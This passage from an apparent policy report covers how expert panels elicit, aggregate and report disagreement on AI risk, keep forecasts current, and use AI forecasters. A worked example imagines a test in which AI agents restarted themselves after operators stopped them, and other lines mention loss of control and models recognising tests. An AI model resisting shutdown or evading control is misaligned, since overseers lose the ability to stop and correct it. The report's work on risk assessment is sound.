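A vote also hides how likely each member thinks a risk is. Suppose all 60 members think there is a 30% chance that a model poses a concrete risk. If the chair asks whether the model is dangerous, they may all say no, because each thinks it is probably safe. If the chair asks whether there is "reason to suspect" a risk, which is the test in the Act, they may all say yes. Members could also interpret that phrase differently, so that one votes yes at 5% and another only at 50%.

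The panel could avoid this by agreeing on a threshold in advance, such as 10%, and asking each member for a probability. The alert would have majority support if at least 31 members answered 10% or more. This would keep the legal voting rule, and the AI Office could also see whether the members below the threshold answered 9% or 0.1%.

### The proposal of two-thirds votes for the UN panel

Morse and colleagues proposed that the UN panel require a two-thirds majority for several decisions. A council of 40 member states would need this majority to approve the annual report or change the experts' text, and the main expert committee would need it to approve the working groups' reports. The committee would seek consensus on the annual report, but would normally include every credible position, so its members would have to agree only on how to describe the disagreement. Individual states could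 add dissenting footnotes.

Morse and colleagues chose a two-thirds rule partly for speed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works by consensus, but its reports take years, while the AI panel has to report annually. Under a two-thirds rule, a single government could not block a report.

If all 40 states voted, the two-thirds rule would require 27 votes to change the experts' text, so any 14 states could protect it. That many could also stop the council from approving the report. A better rule might let the experts' text stand unless two-thirds of the states voted to change it. The UN did not adopt the proposed council, and governments do not approve the panel's findings.

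A two-thirds rule suits routine reports better than urgent warnings. In a committee of 15 independent members who are each right 60% of the time, at least ten would support a justified warning only 40% of the time. A simple majority of eight would do so 79% of the time, but the chance of supporting an unjustified warning would rise from 3% to 21%. Under a two-thirds rule, the committee could also face the doctrinal paradox, in which it accepts each reason for a conclusion but rejects the conclusion. When there are two reasons and one conclusion, preventing this requires more than two-thirds of the votes. The committee would then need 11 votes, which would make urgent warnings even less likely.

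Requiring a unanimous vote for a warning can also hide doubts that a government needs to know about. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that juries that need a unanimous verdict may convict more innocent people than juries that decide by majority. A juror's vote to convict changes the verdict only if everyone else also votes to convict. A juror who realises this may decide that the others must have good evidence, and vote to convict despite their own doubts. For the same reason, members of an expert panel could vote for a warning that they doubt.

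## Reporting disagreement and minority views

Once a panel has voted or averaged its answers, it has to decide what to tell the government about the members who disagreed. It can leave out their views, say only that experts differ, or print the views and the reasons for them. The *International AI Safety Report* had written rules for this from the start, while the UN panel had published none when its first report appeared.

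### The dispute procedure of the *International AI Safety Report*

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures* (February 2024) sets rules for handling disagreement over the report's text. Governments and international organisations nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, and the chair and secretariat first seek consensus among them. If meetings do not produce a consensus, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final draft, and any member who still disagrees may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Under a separate rule, reports should acknowledge where and why the wider expert community is divided.

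The rules give the right to a printed note only to the nominated panel, not to the writers or senior advisers, although some of them disagree sharply about AI. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, was one of the writers of the 2026 edition. His co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and so was Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

One edition, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, May 2024), did print a dissent. Its final appendix, "Differing views", contains two notes from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's panel member. In the first, Seoighe objected that the tone was too negative and could make the outlook seem bleak whatever governments did, which might weaken the report's influence on them. In the second, Seoighe asked future editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, possible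 regulation, and human rights assessments, whose absence Seoighe called a significant omission. Seoighe did not dispute the likelihood of any particular risk in either note, and the appendix contains no reply from the chair.

The next two editions have no such appendix. In Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the contributors still wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The missing appendix does not prove that every panel member accepted the text, since the rules also allow footnotes and some members may have preferred not to object in public. The 2026 edition moved away from the scope Seoighe had asked for, concentrating on risks from the most advanced systems and leaving broader concerns, such as human rights, to other bodies.

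It is unclear whether the rules changed for 2026. The original procedure covered only the interim report and the first full one, and the UK government was supposed to review it before any later edition. As of July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel and principles and procedures* (2024) listed only one update, to the panel's membership, and still allowed members to have dissenting views noted. In describing how they produced the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say the writers considered the panel's feedback and used it "where appropriate", but they do not mention an option to print a differing view.

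The United States had a panel member for the first two publications but declined to back the 2026 edition. A government that withholds its backing registers a protest, but readers can't tell which finding it disputes, if any.

The 2026 edition does describe disagreement in the wider field. On loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find such scenarios implausible while others think them likely enough to deserve attention. They trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. That helps an official understand the argument but not how common each view is, because "some" and "others" would be equally accurate whether 5% or 95% of experts found loss of control implausible.

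### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

The UN panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. In a disclaimer to its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel described the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and added that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral [presumably 'unanimous'], agreement with the findings".

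A week later, Tucker and colleagues accused the panel of downplaying its members' disagreements and also questioned its funding. They argued that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that an independent panel is valuable because it can show where they disagree. They asked the panel to publish what it counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions, and to print competing views with the basis for each.

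The critics misquoted the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that every member rejected something. The actual wording means only that no member had to accept everything. But their main complaint holds, because readers cannot tell from the disclaimer which findings any member rejected, or how many members did so.

The panel listed seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions. One was AI's effect on productivity, where it explained that forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and what new tasks it will create. The panel offered the seven areas as examples, and loss of control is not among them. A gap in the evidence is also different from a disagreement, since 40 members could all agree that the evidence is thin.

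The panel does not seem to have answered the criticism directly. At the launch, before the criticism appeared, its co-chair Maria Ressa acknowledged the members' evident differences but said that they had found a shared language in the science, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). The panel had first met only four months earlier, which left little time to negotiate statements of dissent. However, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for the panel's design, had already mentioned "notes of dissenting opinions".

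### Words that hide a disagreement

Agreed wording can hide disagreement about how likely an event is. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

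The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent this by giving each term a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Readers often misinterpret terms such as "very likely" even when the terms have official probability ranges. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested sentences from IPCC reports on members of the public in 24 countries. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so "very likely" seemed less likely to them and "very unlikely" seemed more likely. Their answers came closer to the official ranges when the sentences included the numbers beside the words.

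The probability ranges attached to words like "unlikely" are too wide for rare catastrophes. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics ended with a 0.12% estimate of existential catastrophe and the worried group with 20%. Both groups could sign a statement that such a catastrophe is "unlikely", because the word covers anything from 0% to 33%. A panel on AI risk should therefore report the numbers themselves, at least for anything below 10%.

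### Evidence, agreement and confidence

The IPCC also grades how well founded a finding is. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings it derives a confidence level on a five-point scale from very low to very high. If it can quantify the finding, it adds a probability from the table above, usually only when confidence is high.

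An AI panel could use the same grades. It might report robust evidence and high agreement that AI models sometimes recognise when someone is testing them, but limited evidence and low agreement that AI will escape human control by 2050.

An advisory report would need to print separate ratings for the amount of evidence and the level of agreement, because a confidence rating alone doesn't show the reason for doubt. "Medium confidence" could describe a finding based on a few studies that all specialists interpret the same way, or one based on many studies that they interpret differently. In the first case a government should fund more data collection, while in the second a test of the rival interpretations would help more.

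Agreement in the IPCC's sense concerns the state of the science, so it does not show how many of a chapter's authors dissent. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC handles such dissent. Authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. If they fail, they can set out rival interpretations and attach comments from dissenting authors or reviewers. Bommasani, who helped write all three editions of the AI safety report, considers it the best summary of the evidence on AI, but argued before the UN set up its panel that no institution was yet doing the separate work of forming a consensus.

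The IPCC is a flawed model in one respect. Tucker and colleagues point out that governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, so diplomacy can affect the wording officials are most likely to read.

### What consensus left out of sea-level forecasts

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any speed-up in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the ocean, because scientists had no accepted way to model it. The IPCC mentioned the omission in the text, but a planner who looked only at the range would have prepared for 59 centimetres at most.

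Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that seeking consensus had led the IPCC to play down more extreme possibilities. Models that share the same assumptions tend to give similar answers, so a narrow range of results can partly reflect factors they all omit. They wanted future reports to give much more attention to outlying possibilities, including ones that models could not yet quantify.

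It is hard to separate the effects of pressure for consensus from those of the lack of usable ice models in 2007. But by 2021 the IPCC reported both the agreed range and the possibility beyond it. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 centimetres to 1.01 metres by 2100, and added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

The same approach would suit AI risks, where a panel may agree on cyberattacks and fraud but not on loss of control. If the panel reports figures only for risks it has an accepted way to model, officials may assume the others are zero.

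### Dissent in the 2002 estimate on Iraq

American intelligence agencies have printed formal dissents for decades, often as footnotes to their joint assessments, called National Intelligence Estimates. In October 2002 they produced an estimate on Iraq's weapons for the president and Congress. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade.

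The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and the estimate included its reasons in the opening summary. The bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons, and declined to predict when Iraq might have them. Much of the argument concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists, thought they were probably for something else, and the State Department's bureau accepted that view. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

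The dissent had little effect, partly because most people never saw it. The public version, which the government released the same month, said that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not name them or explain that they included the leading experts on centrifuges. It also left out the State Department's wider doubts about the nuclear programme. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the public version for dropping such qualifications.

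This case shows that a dissent needs to appear in every version of a report, including the shortest, with enough detail for readers to judge the dissenters' expertise. It does not show that dissenters are usually right. The State Department's bureau shared the mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the Energy Department believed that the nuclear programme was restarting, despite its view of the tubes.

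### Minority opinions on food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has a firmer rule. Under the EU law that created it in 2002, its scientific panels adopt opinions by majority and must record minority opinions, which EFSA publishes with the majority opinion.

One of these minority opinions now looks far-sighted. In 2010 an EFSA panel kept the safe daily intake of bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics, at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. One member argued that the limit should be temporary because recent studies raised doubts about the safety of lower doses. EFSA set a temporary limit of 4 micrograms in 2015, then cut it to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower, in 2023. The case shows how recording a doubt can help a regulator decide what to re-examine, though a single case cannot show how often EFSA's minorities turn out to be right.

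Germany's risk assessment institute and the European Medicines Agency both disputed EFSA's 2023 limit. When EFSA and another official body reach conflicting conclusions and cannot resolve them, EU law requires them to publish a joint document explaining the contested points and the uncertainties in the data. Governments could ask the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* for a similar document if the two ever disagree about a major risk, although such disagreements may be rare while Bengio leads both.

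### What published disagreement does to trust

Chairs may fear that the public will trust a panel less if it admits to doubt. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements that the figure was uncertain reduced it more.

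Giving a range may even increase trust in experts. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) found that Americans trusted scientists more when a forecast of sea-level rise included both a best and a worst case than when it gave a single figure. A worst case alone did not have this effect. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made the full damage impossible to quantify.

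Reporting open disagreement between experts seems to do more harm than reporting technical uncertainty. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on uncertainty in science communication and found that reporting technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, usually had neutral or positive effects, while reporting conflict among scientists tended to have negative ones. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy.

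These studies tested members of the public, and an official with time to read the reasons may react differently. Lower trust is also not always a bad result. If experts are split, people who believe in a firm consensus are mistaken, and they may feel misled when the dispute becomes public. Still, the studies give a panel good reason to state its disagreement in numbers and explain what causes it.

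### Fringe views and convenient answers

Printing a minority view can make it seem more popular than it is. Derek Koehler (2016) showed participants how many experts took each side of various questions, and some participants also read one comment from each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts largely agreed from questions on which experts were split, even though they could see the numbers. So reporting how many experts hold each view does not fully protect readers from a false impression of balance.

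A panel can reduce the problem by controlling where a dissent appears and how long it is. It might let any member add a signed statement to an annex, but include a dissent in the summary only if, say, a tenth of the members supported it or it rested on evidence that the others had not been able to examine, such as an unpublished test. The majority should print a short reply so that readers can see whether the other members considered the argument and why it did not persuade them. The AI safety report's appendix in 2024 had no such reply.

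A government may also pick whichever view suits it. The risk is greater when governments nominate the members, because a state could encourage its nominee to dissent and then quote the dissent. Bengio argued for keeping policy recommendations out of the UN panel's work for a related reason. According to Global Issues, he thought they would politicise it. A panel can exclude bare statements of national policy by accepting only dissents about factual claims and asking for the evidence behind them.

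Hiding dissent would not, however, stop governments from choosing the answer they prefer. A minister who wants a reassuring answer on AI can easily find a well-known scientist outside the panel to give one. In 2002 the American government presented its preferred answer to the public by removing most of the dissent. If a panel prints both estimates and the number of members behind each, a minister can still choose the smaller group's answer, but parliament and the press can see this and ask why.

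### What a minority statement should contain

A useful statement of dissent begins with the exact claim in dispute, so that nobody mistakes a difference in wording for a difference in belief, and then gives the minority's probability for that claim. Neither the Irish notes of 2024 nor the State Department's dissent on Iraq included a probability, so it is hard to say how far the dissenters' views were from everyone else's.

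The report should give each side's reasons and identify the evidence that the two sides interpret differently. It should also include how many members hold each view and how independent they are of one another, because four members who worked on the same experiment may all have made the same mistake. Naming members lets readers judge their expertise, though the secretariat may need to withhold the names of those who fear their employer or government. Both sides should state in advance what would change their minds.

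Suppose a panel of 20 has answered the earlier question about an AI agent that breaks into another organisation's systems during 2027, outlasts attempts to stop it and causes at least €10 million in losses. Its summary might read:

> Sixteen members put the probability of such an event at between 1% and 6%, averaging 3%. Four members put it at between 15% and 30%, averaging 20%. The four cite a government test in which agents restarted themselves in 6 of 40 trials after their operator stopped them. They expect agents to do the same on commercial networks, where companies increasingly let agents manage their own cloud accounts. Three of the four helped design the test. The majority replies that the test network had no security staff and weaker access controls than most companies use. The laboratory will repeat the test in March with ordinary commercial security. If agents restart themselves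 in at least three of 40 trials, the four would raise their estimate to 30% and the majority would raise its estimate to 12%. Otherwise, the four would lower theirs to 5% and the majority would lower its estimate to 2%.

An average of all 20 answers, 6.4%, would lie outside both groups' ranges, and a median would hide the minority altogether.

Readers can also use the figures to check whether each side is consistent. The four's current estimate of 20% is consistent only if they think the agents have a 60% chance of passing the new test, since 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. The majority's figures imply a 10% chance, since 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%. The two groups therefore disagree most about whether the agents will pass in March, and much less about how worried to be afterwards.

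## Keeping advice current when the evidence moves

A panel's estimate reflects the evidence its members had when they answered. In AI, that evidence can go out of date before the panel publishes its report.

### How far forecasts fell behind

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

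Todd's own forecasts were faster than most, and several still fell far short. They included scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which uses problems from programming competitions:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
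| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

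Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054, but AI solved two of the prize problems in 2026, Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Even that summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one by the end of the year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

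Todd gives two reasons for the slow forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects two more points next time will guess far too low.

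However, some forecasters did well. Epoch AI, a research institute, helped analyse the forecasts that 421 people made about 2025. Most of them followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high for a software one (88%, against a result of 81%).

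The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far. A government therefore can't correct its experts by assuming everything will happen faster than they forecast, because they mostly underestimated capabilities and revenue but not society's response. Many of the misses also share one cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of independent misses would be.

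### Estimates overtaken during a survey

Some forecasts go out of date while experts are still answering. The eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about METR's "time horizon". This is the length, in hours of human expert work, of the longest software tasks an AI system can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

The median expert expected AI to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model that nearly matched this forecast, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

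The ninth wave, which closed on 10 June, asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. Two days after the wave closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. The forecast remained open, but the panel had made it without knowing how willing the US government was to intervene.

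Experts can also be behind on what AI can do. In a 2025 study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, most of the experts did not expect AI to reach a critical threshold until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had crossed it in early 2025. A briefing on current test results might have helped these experts more than another round of forecasting.

### Annual reports, updates and event briefs

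The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, so an annual report can be accurate in February and badly out of date by autumn. The *International AI Safety Report* added two shorter Key Updates to help fill the gap between its January 2025 and February 2026 editions. The first came out in October 2025, and the second, on safeguards and risk management, came out in November.

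These updates shortened the longest wait for new material from about a year to nearly nine months. Even spacing would have cut it to about four months. Short updates also take less writing and reviewing than a full edition. But they leave the rest of the main report unchanged, so officials have to work out for themselves which chapters are still accurate.

The UN panel responds to particular events with thematic briefs. It released the first, on the Hugging Face intrusion, on 21 September 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Without the brief, governments might have waited until the panel's full report in 2027 for its view. The panel published it as an "advance unedited version", giving up some polish to reach world leaders while they were gathering for the General Assembly.

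Event briefs can also distort a government's picture of the risk, because panels write them about dramatic incidents rather than slow changes. A panel could reduce this problem by also writing a brief when something its members expected does not happen. Nobody seems to have tested whether either kind of brief improves officials' decisions.

### Asking the same people again

A repeated survey shows how opinion changes, which a single report can't. LEAP surveys its panel about once a month, but each wave mostly covers new subjects. Wave 8 was the first to repeat a question from Wave 1, about nine months later.

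The question used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists gave probabilities for the level AI would reach by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute compared only people who had answered both times, so a change in membership could not produce a false trend:

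| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts and ended just above where the experts had started. Although the average answer rose only slightly, about a quarter of people changed theirs by more than one level, with 15% moving up and 11% moving down. The other 74% or so stayed within one level of their first answer.

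It is hard to say whether the panel changed its views enough. AI had exceeded many forecasts in those nine months, but a benchmark score in mathematics may be a poor guide to society in 2040. Asking the same few questions every three months would help the organisers see which events changed panellists' minds. But it would leave less room for new questions, and panellists might just repeat their old answers.

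### Weekly pooling during COVID-19

The British government had a much faster system during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its modelling group met at least weekly throughout 2020 and grew to around 50 members, according to *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*. One of the group's main products was an estimate of R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

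*Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as it worked from 2021. Every week, the modelling teams sent in their estimates as five percentiles. Government staff combined these with equal weights, using a method that allows for real differences between the models as well as chance. The modellers then met to explain why their results differed. They could leave a model out that week only if it had a clear error or behaved in a way that made no epidemiological sense. A review group approved the final range, and the government published it to one decimal place, always rounding outwards so that it did not look too precise.

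The meetings mattered because the models could give conflicting results. In September 2021, models that used confirmed cases put R between 0.98 and 1.15, while models that used hospital data put it between 0.80 and 0.93. A government with only one type of model would have been far too confident about whether the epidemic was growing or shrinking.

The system was robust as long as more than five models took part, but it took a lot of work and relied on outside academics. Although R was published weekly, from March 2021 each figure described the situation two weeks earlier, because infections take time to show up in the data. Nobody can observe R directly, so the group had no simple way to score the models. There is no simple way to score estimates of AI catastrophe either.

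The group also projected hospital admissions, beds and deaths four to six weeks ahead, which can be checked. Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024) checked the projections for November 2021 to December 2022 in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*. The combined projection for admissions was more reliable than any single model, although one model had a slightly better typical score. The combined projections did worst around peaks and troughs, when officials most needed them. All the models tended to predict too many admissions, especially near peaks, so averaging them could not remove this error.

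When the Omicron variant emerged, the group shortened its projections, in one case to two weeks. After a surprising new model, an AI panel could similarly give estimates for the next three months and withhold its five-year figures until members had studied the evidence. It could also adapt the group's weekly cycle, perhaps to a monthly one, using risk models that link test results to expected harm. But epidemic modellers constantly received new counts of cases and deaths. AI panels have no comparable data on most harms, so they might update often without learning much.

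### How AI forecasters work

AI systems can now produce forecasts within minutes. An AI forecaster is usually a language model with added software that guides it through research on a question. The system from the company Cassi AI breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. It then collects recent information and discards whatever is irrelevant or old. Several models make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.

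Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which the forecasting system FutureSearch estimated the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a forecast of 7%. A rival system's forecast was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. This agreement does not show that any of the forecasts is right. But at $8 per question, a panel could update 100 forecasts every week for about $42,000 a year.

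In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of AI on ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute benchmark, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

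AI did equally well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions open to people and machines. The best AI system came third in spring 2026. That summer, an AI system won for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Forecasters on Metaculus had given this a 15% chance. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, nevertheless compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

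### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are normally central to their method. Newer AI systems also answered entirely different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

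The company also objects that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that no forecaster on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market price after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. The finding therefore does not show that people are better, but it is a warning for advisory panels because most of their questions have no market price to copy.

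Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer. Metaculus provides a better test of its main objection, because people and machines answer the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them. They competed with a team of ten AI systems, which Metaculus had chosen for their results on other questions. The AI systems could not see the professionals' forecasts. For an event that happens, the score is:

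Score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20, so it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The average was −1.25 in spring 2026 (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*) and −0.26 that summer (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from luck.

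These results make it hard to argue that old human forecasts explain AI's success. But all the questions had answers within months, so the results do not show that AI can judge risks over decades. In the summer, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12, far worse than the best ten. The best systems may also share errors. All ten of the top-ranked systems whose makers answered a Metaculus survey in spring used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. A panel that consulted all ten would get much less than ten independent opinions, and they would all rely on a model built by a company whose risks the panel was assessing.

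### Where AI forecasters are weaker

AI forecasters do worse on conditional questions, such as how likely an accident is if a law passes, than on ordinary ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025, the gap in accuracy was significant, and the AI systems of the time seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. Experts told Alexander that AI had probably improved since then but was still worse than top superforecasters.

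The institute is also using a computer game similar to *Civilization* to study whether AI can predict the effects of a single decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with a real law. Until such tests have results, a panel should not rely on AI to compare policies.

Like human forecasters, AI forecasting systems underestimate AI progress. One possible reason is the advice they receive. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own systems to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for most questions, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest ended in "no". But it would have made forecasts of AI progress too low in 2025 and 2026. Some forecasting experts doubt that AI is a special case, and one unexpectedly fast trend could explain many of the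 misses.

A December 2025 comparison suggests a similar problem with risk estimates. Murray and colleagues asked language models to answer as cybersecurity experts, using the same questions they gave nine real experts. The models' estimates were close to the experts' for probabilities, such as the chance that one stage of an attack succeeds. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the models' estimates often implied a much smaller effect from AI than the experts' did.

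The models therefore estimated a lower total risk than the experts did, and the gap grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The models' estimates were also more confident. Nobody knows which estimates were right, and nine experts are a small sample. But a government that replaced its experts with these models would have received lower, more confident estimates for the most powerful systems, which it knows least about.

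A safer use for AI forecasters is to watch for change between meetings. A panel could run the same system on the same questions every week and meet if an answer moved sharply. If the system's forecasts are always somewhat too low, the error affects their level more than their movement. The organisers would need to keep the software and the underlying model fixed, or rerun old questions after each upgrade. Otherwise they might mistake a shift caused by the upgrade for one caused by new evidence.

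### Setting triggers in advance

A panel can prepare for some news by agreeing beforehand what its new estimate will be if a certain result appears. The work on cruxes used similar questions to find out why people disagreed, but here the aim is to save time. LEAP's separate risk estimates for slow and rapid AI progress already work a little like this.

Suppose a panel gives a 6% chance that, within a year, an attack carried out mainly by AI agents will close at least ten hospitals for a day. A government laboratory will soon test whether the newest model can break into a copy of a hospital network without human help. It will make 20 attempts. The panel agrees on these responses:

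| Successful attempts | Chance of this result | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 to 9 | 30% | 6% |
| 10 to 20 | 20% | 16% |

The average of the new estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, equals the current estimate, as it should: 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 16% = 6%.

Organisers can also check how much weight the panel gives to the test. Moving from 6% to 16% raises the odds from 0.064 to 0.19, so the panel is treating ten or more successes as about three times as likely if such an attack is coming as if it is not. Members who find that too strong or too weak can object before anyone has seen the result, because afterwards people who dislike the answer will find it easier to criticise the test.

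Murray and colleagues extend this idea to a whole risk model, in which a new benchmark score leads directly to a new estimate of harm. This works only while the benchmark can distinguish between models. Once AI can do every task in the benchmark, the score stops rising even if the danger continues to grow. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

A trigger should name the test and the laboratory, and have an expiry date. For flexibility, a panel could also let any five members request a new estimate when something important happens that no trigger covers. The American directive of June 2026, for example, was clearly relevant to LEAP's question but did not meet the criterion because it came after the models' release.

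People also do not always react to news the way they predicted. A trigger could therefore put the new figure into force provisionally, and each panel member would privately give a fresh estimate within a week. The government would have an answer at once, and the panel could correct it after reading the details.

### Reacting too much or too little

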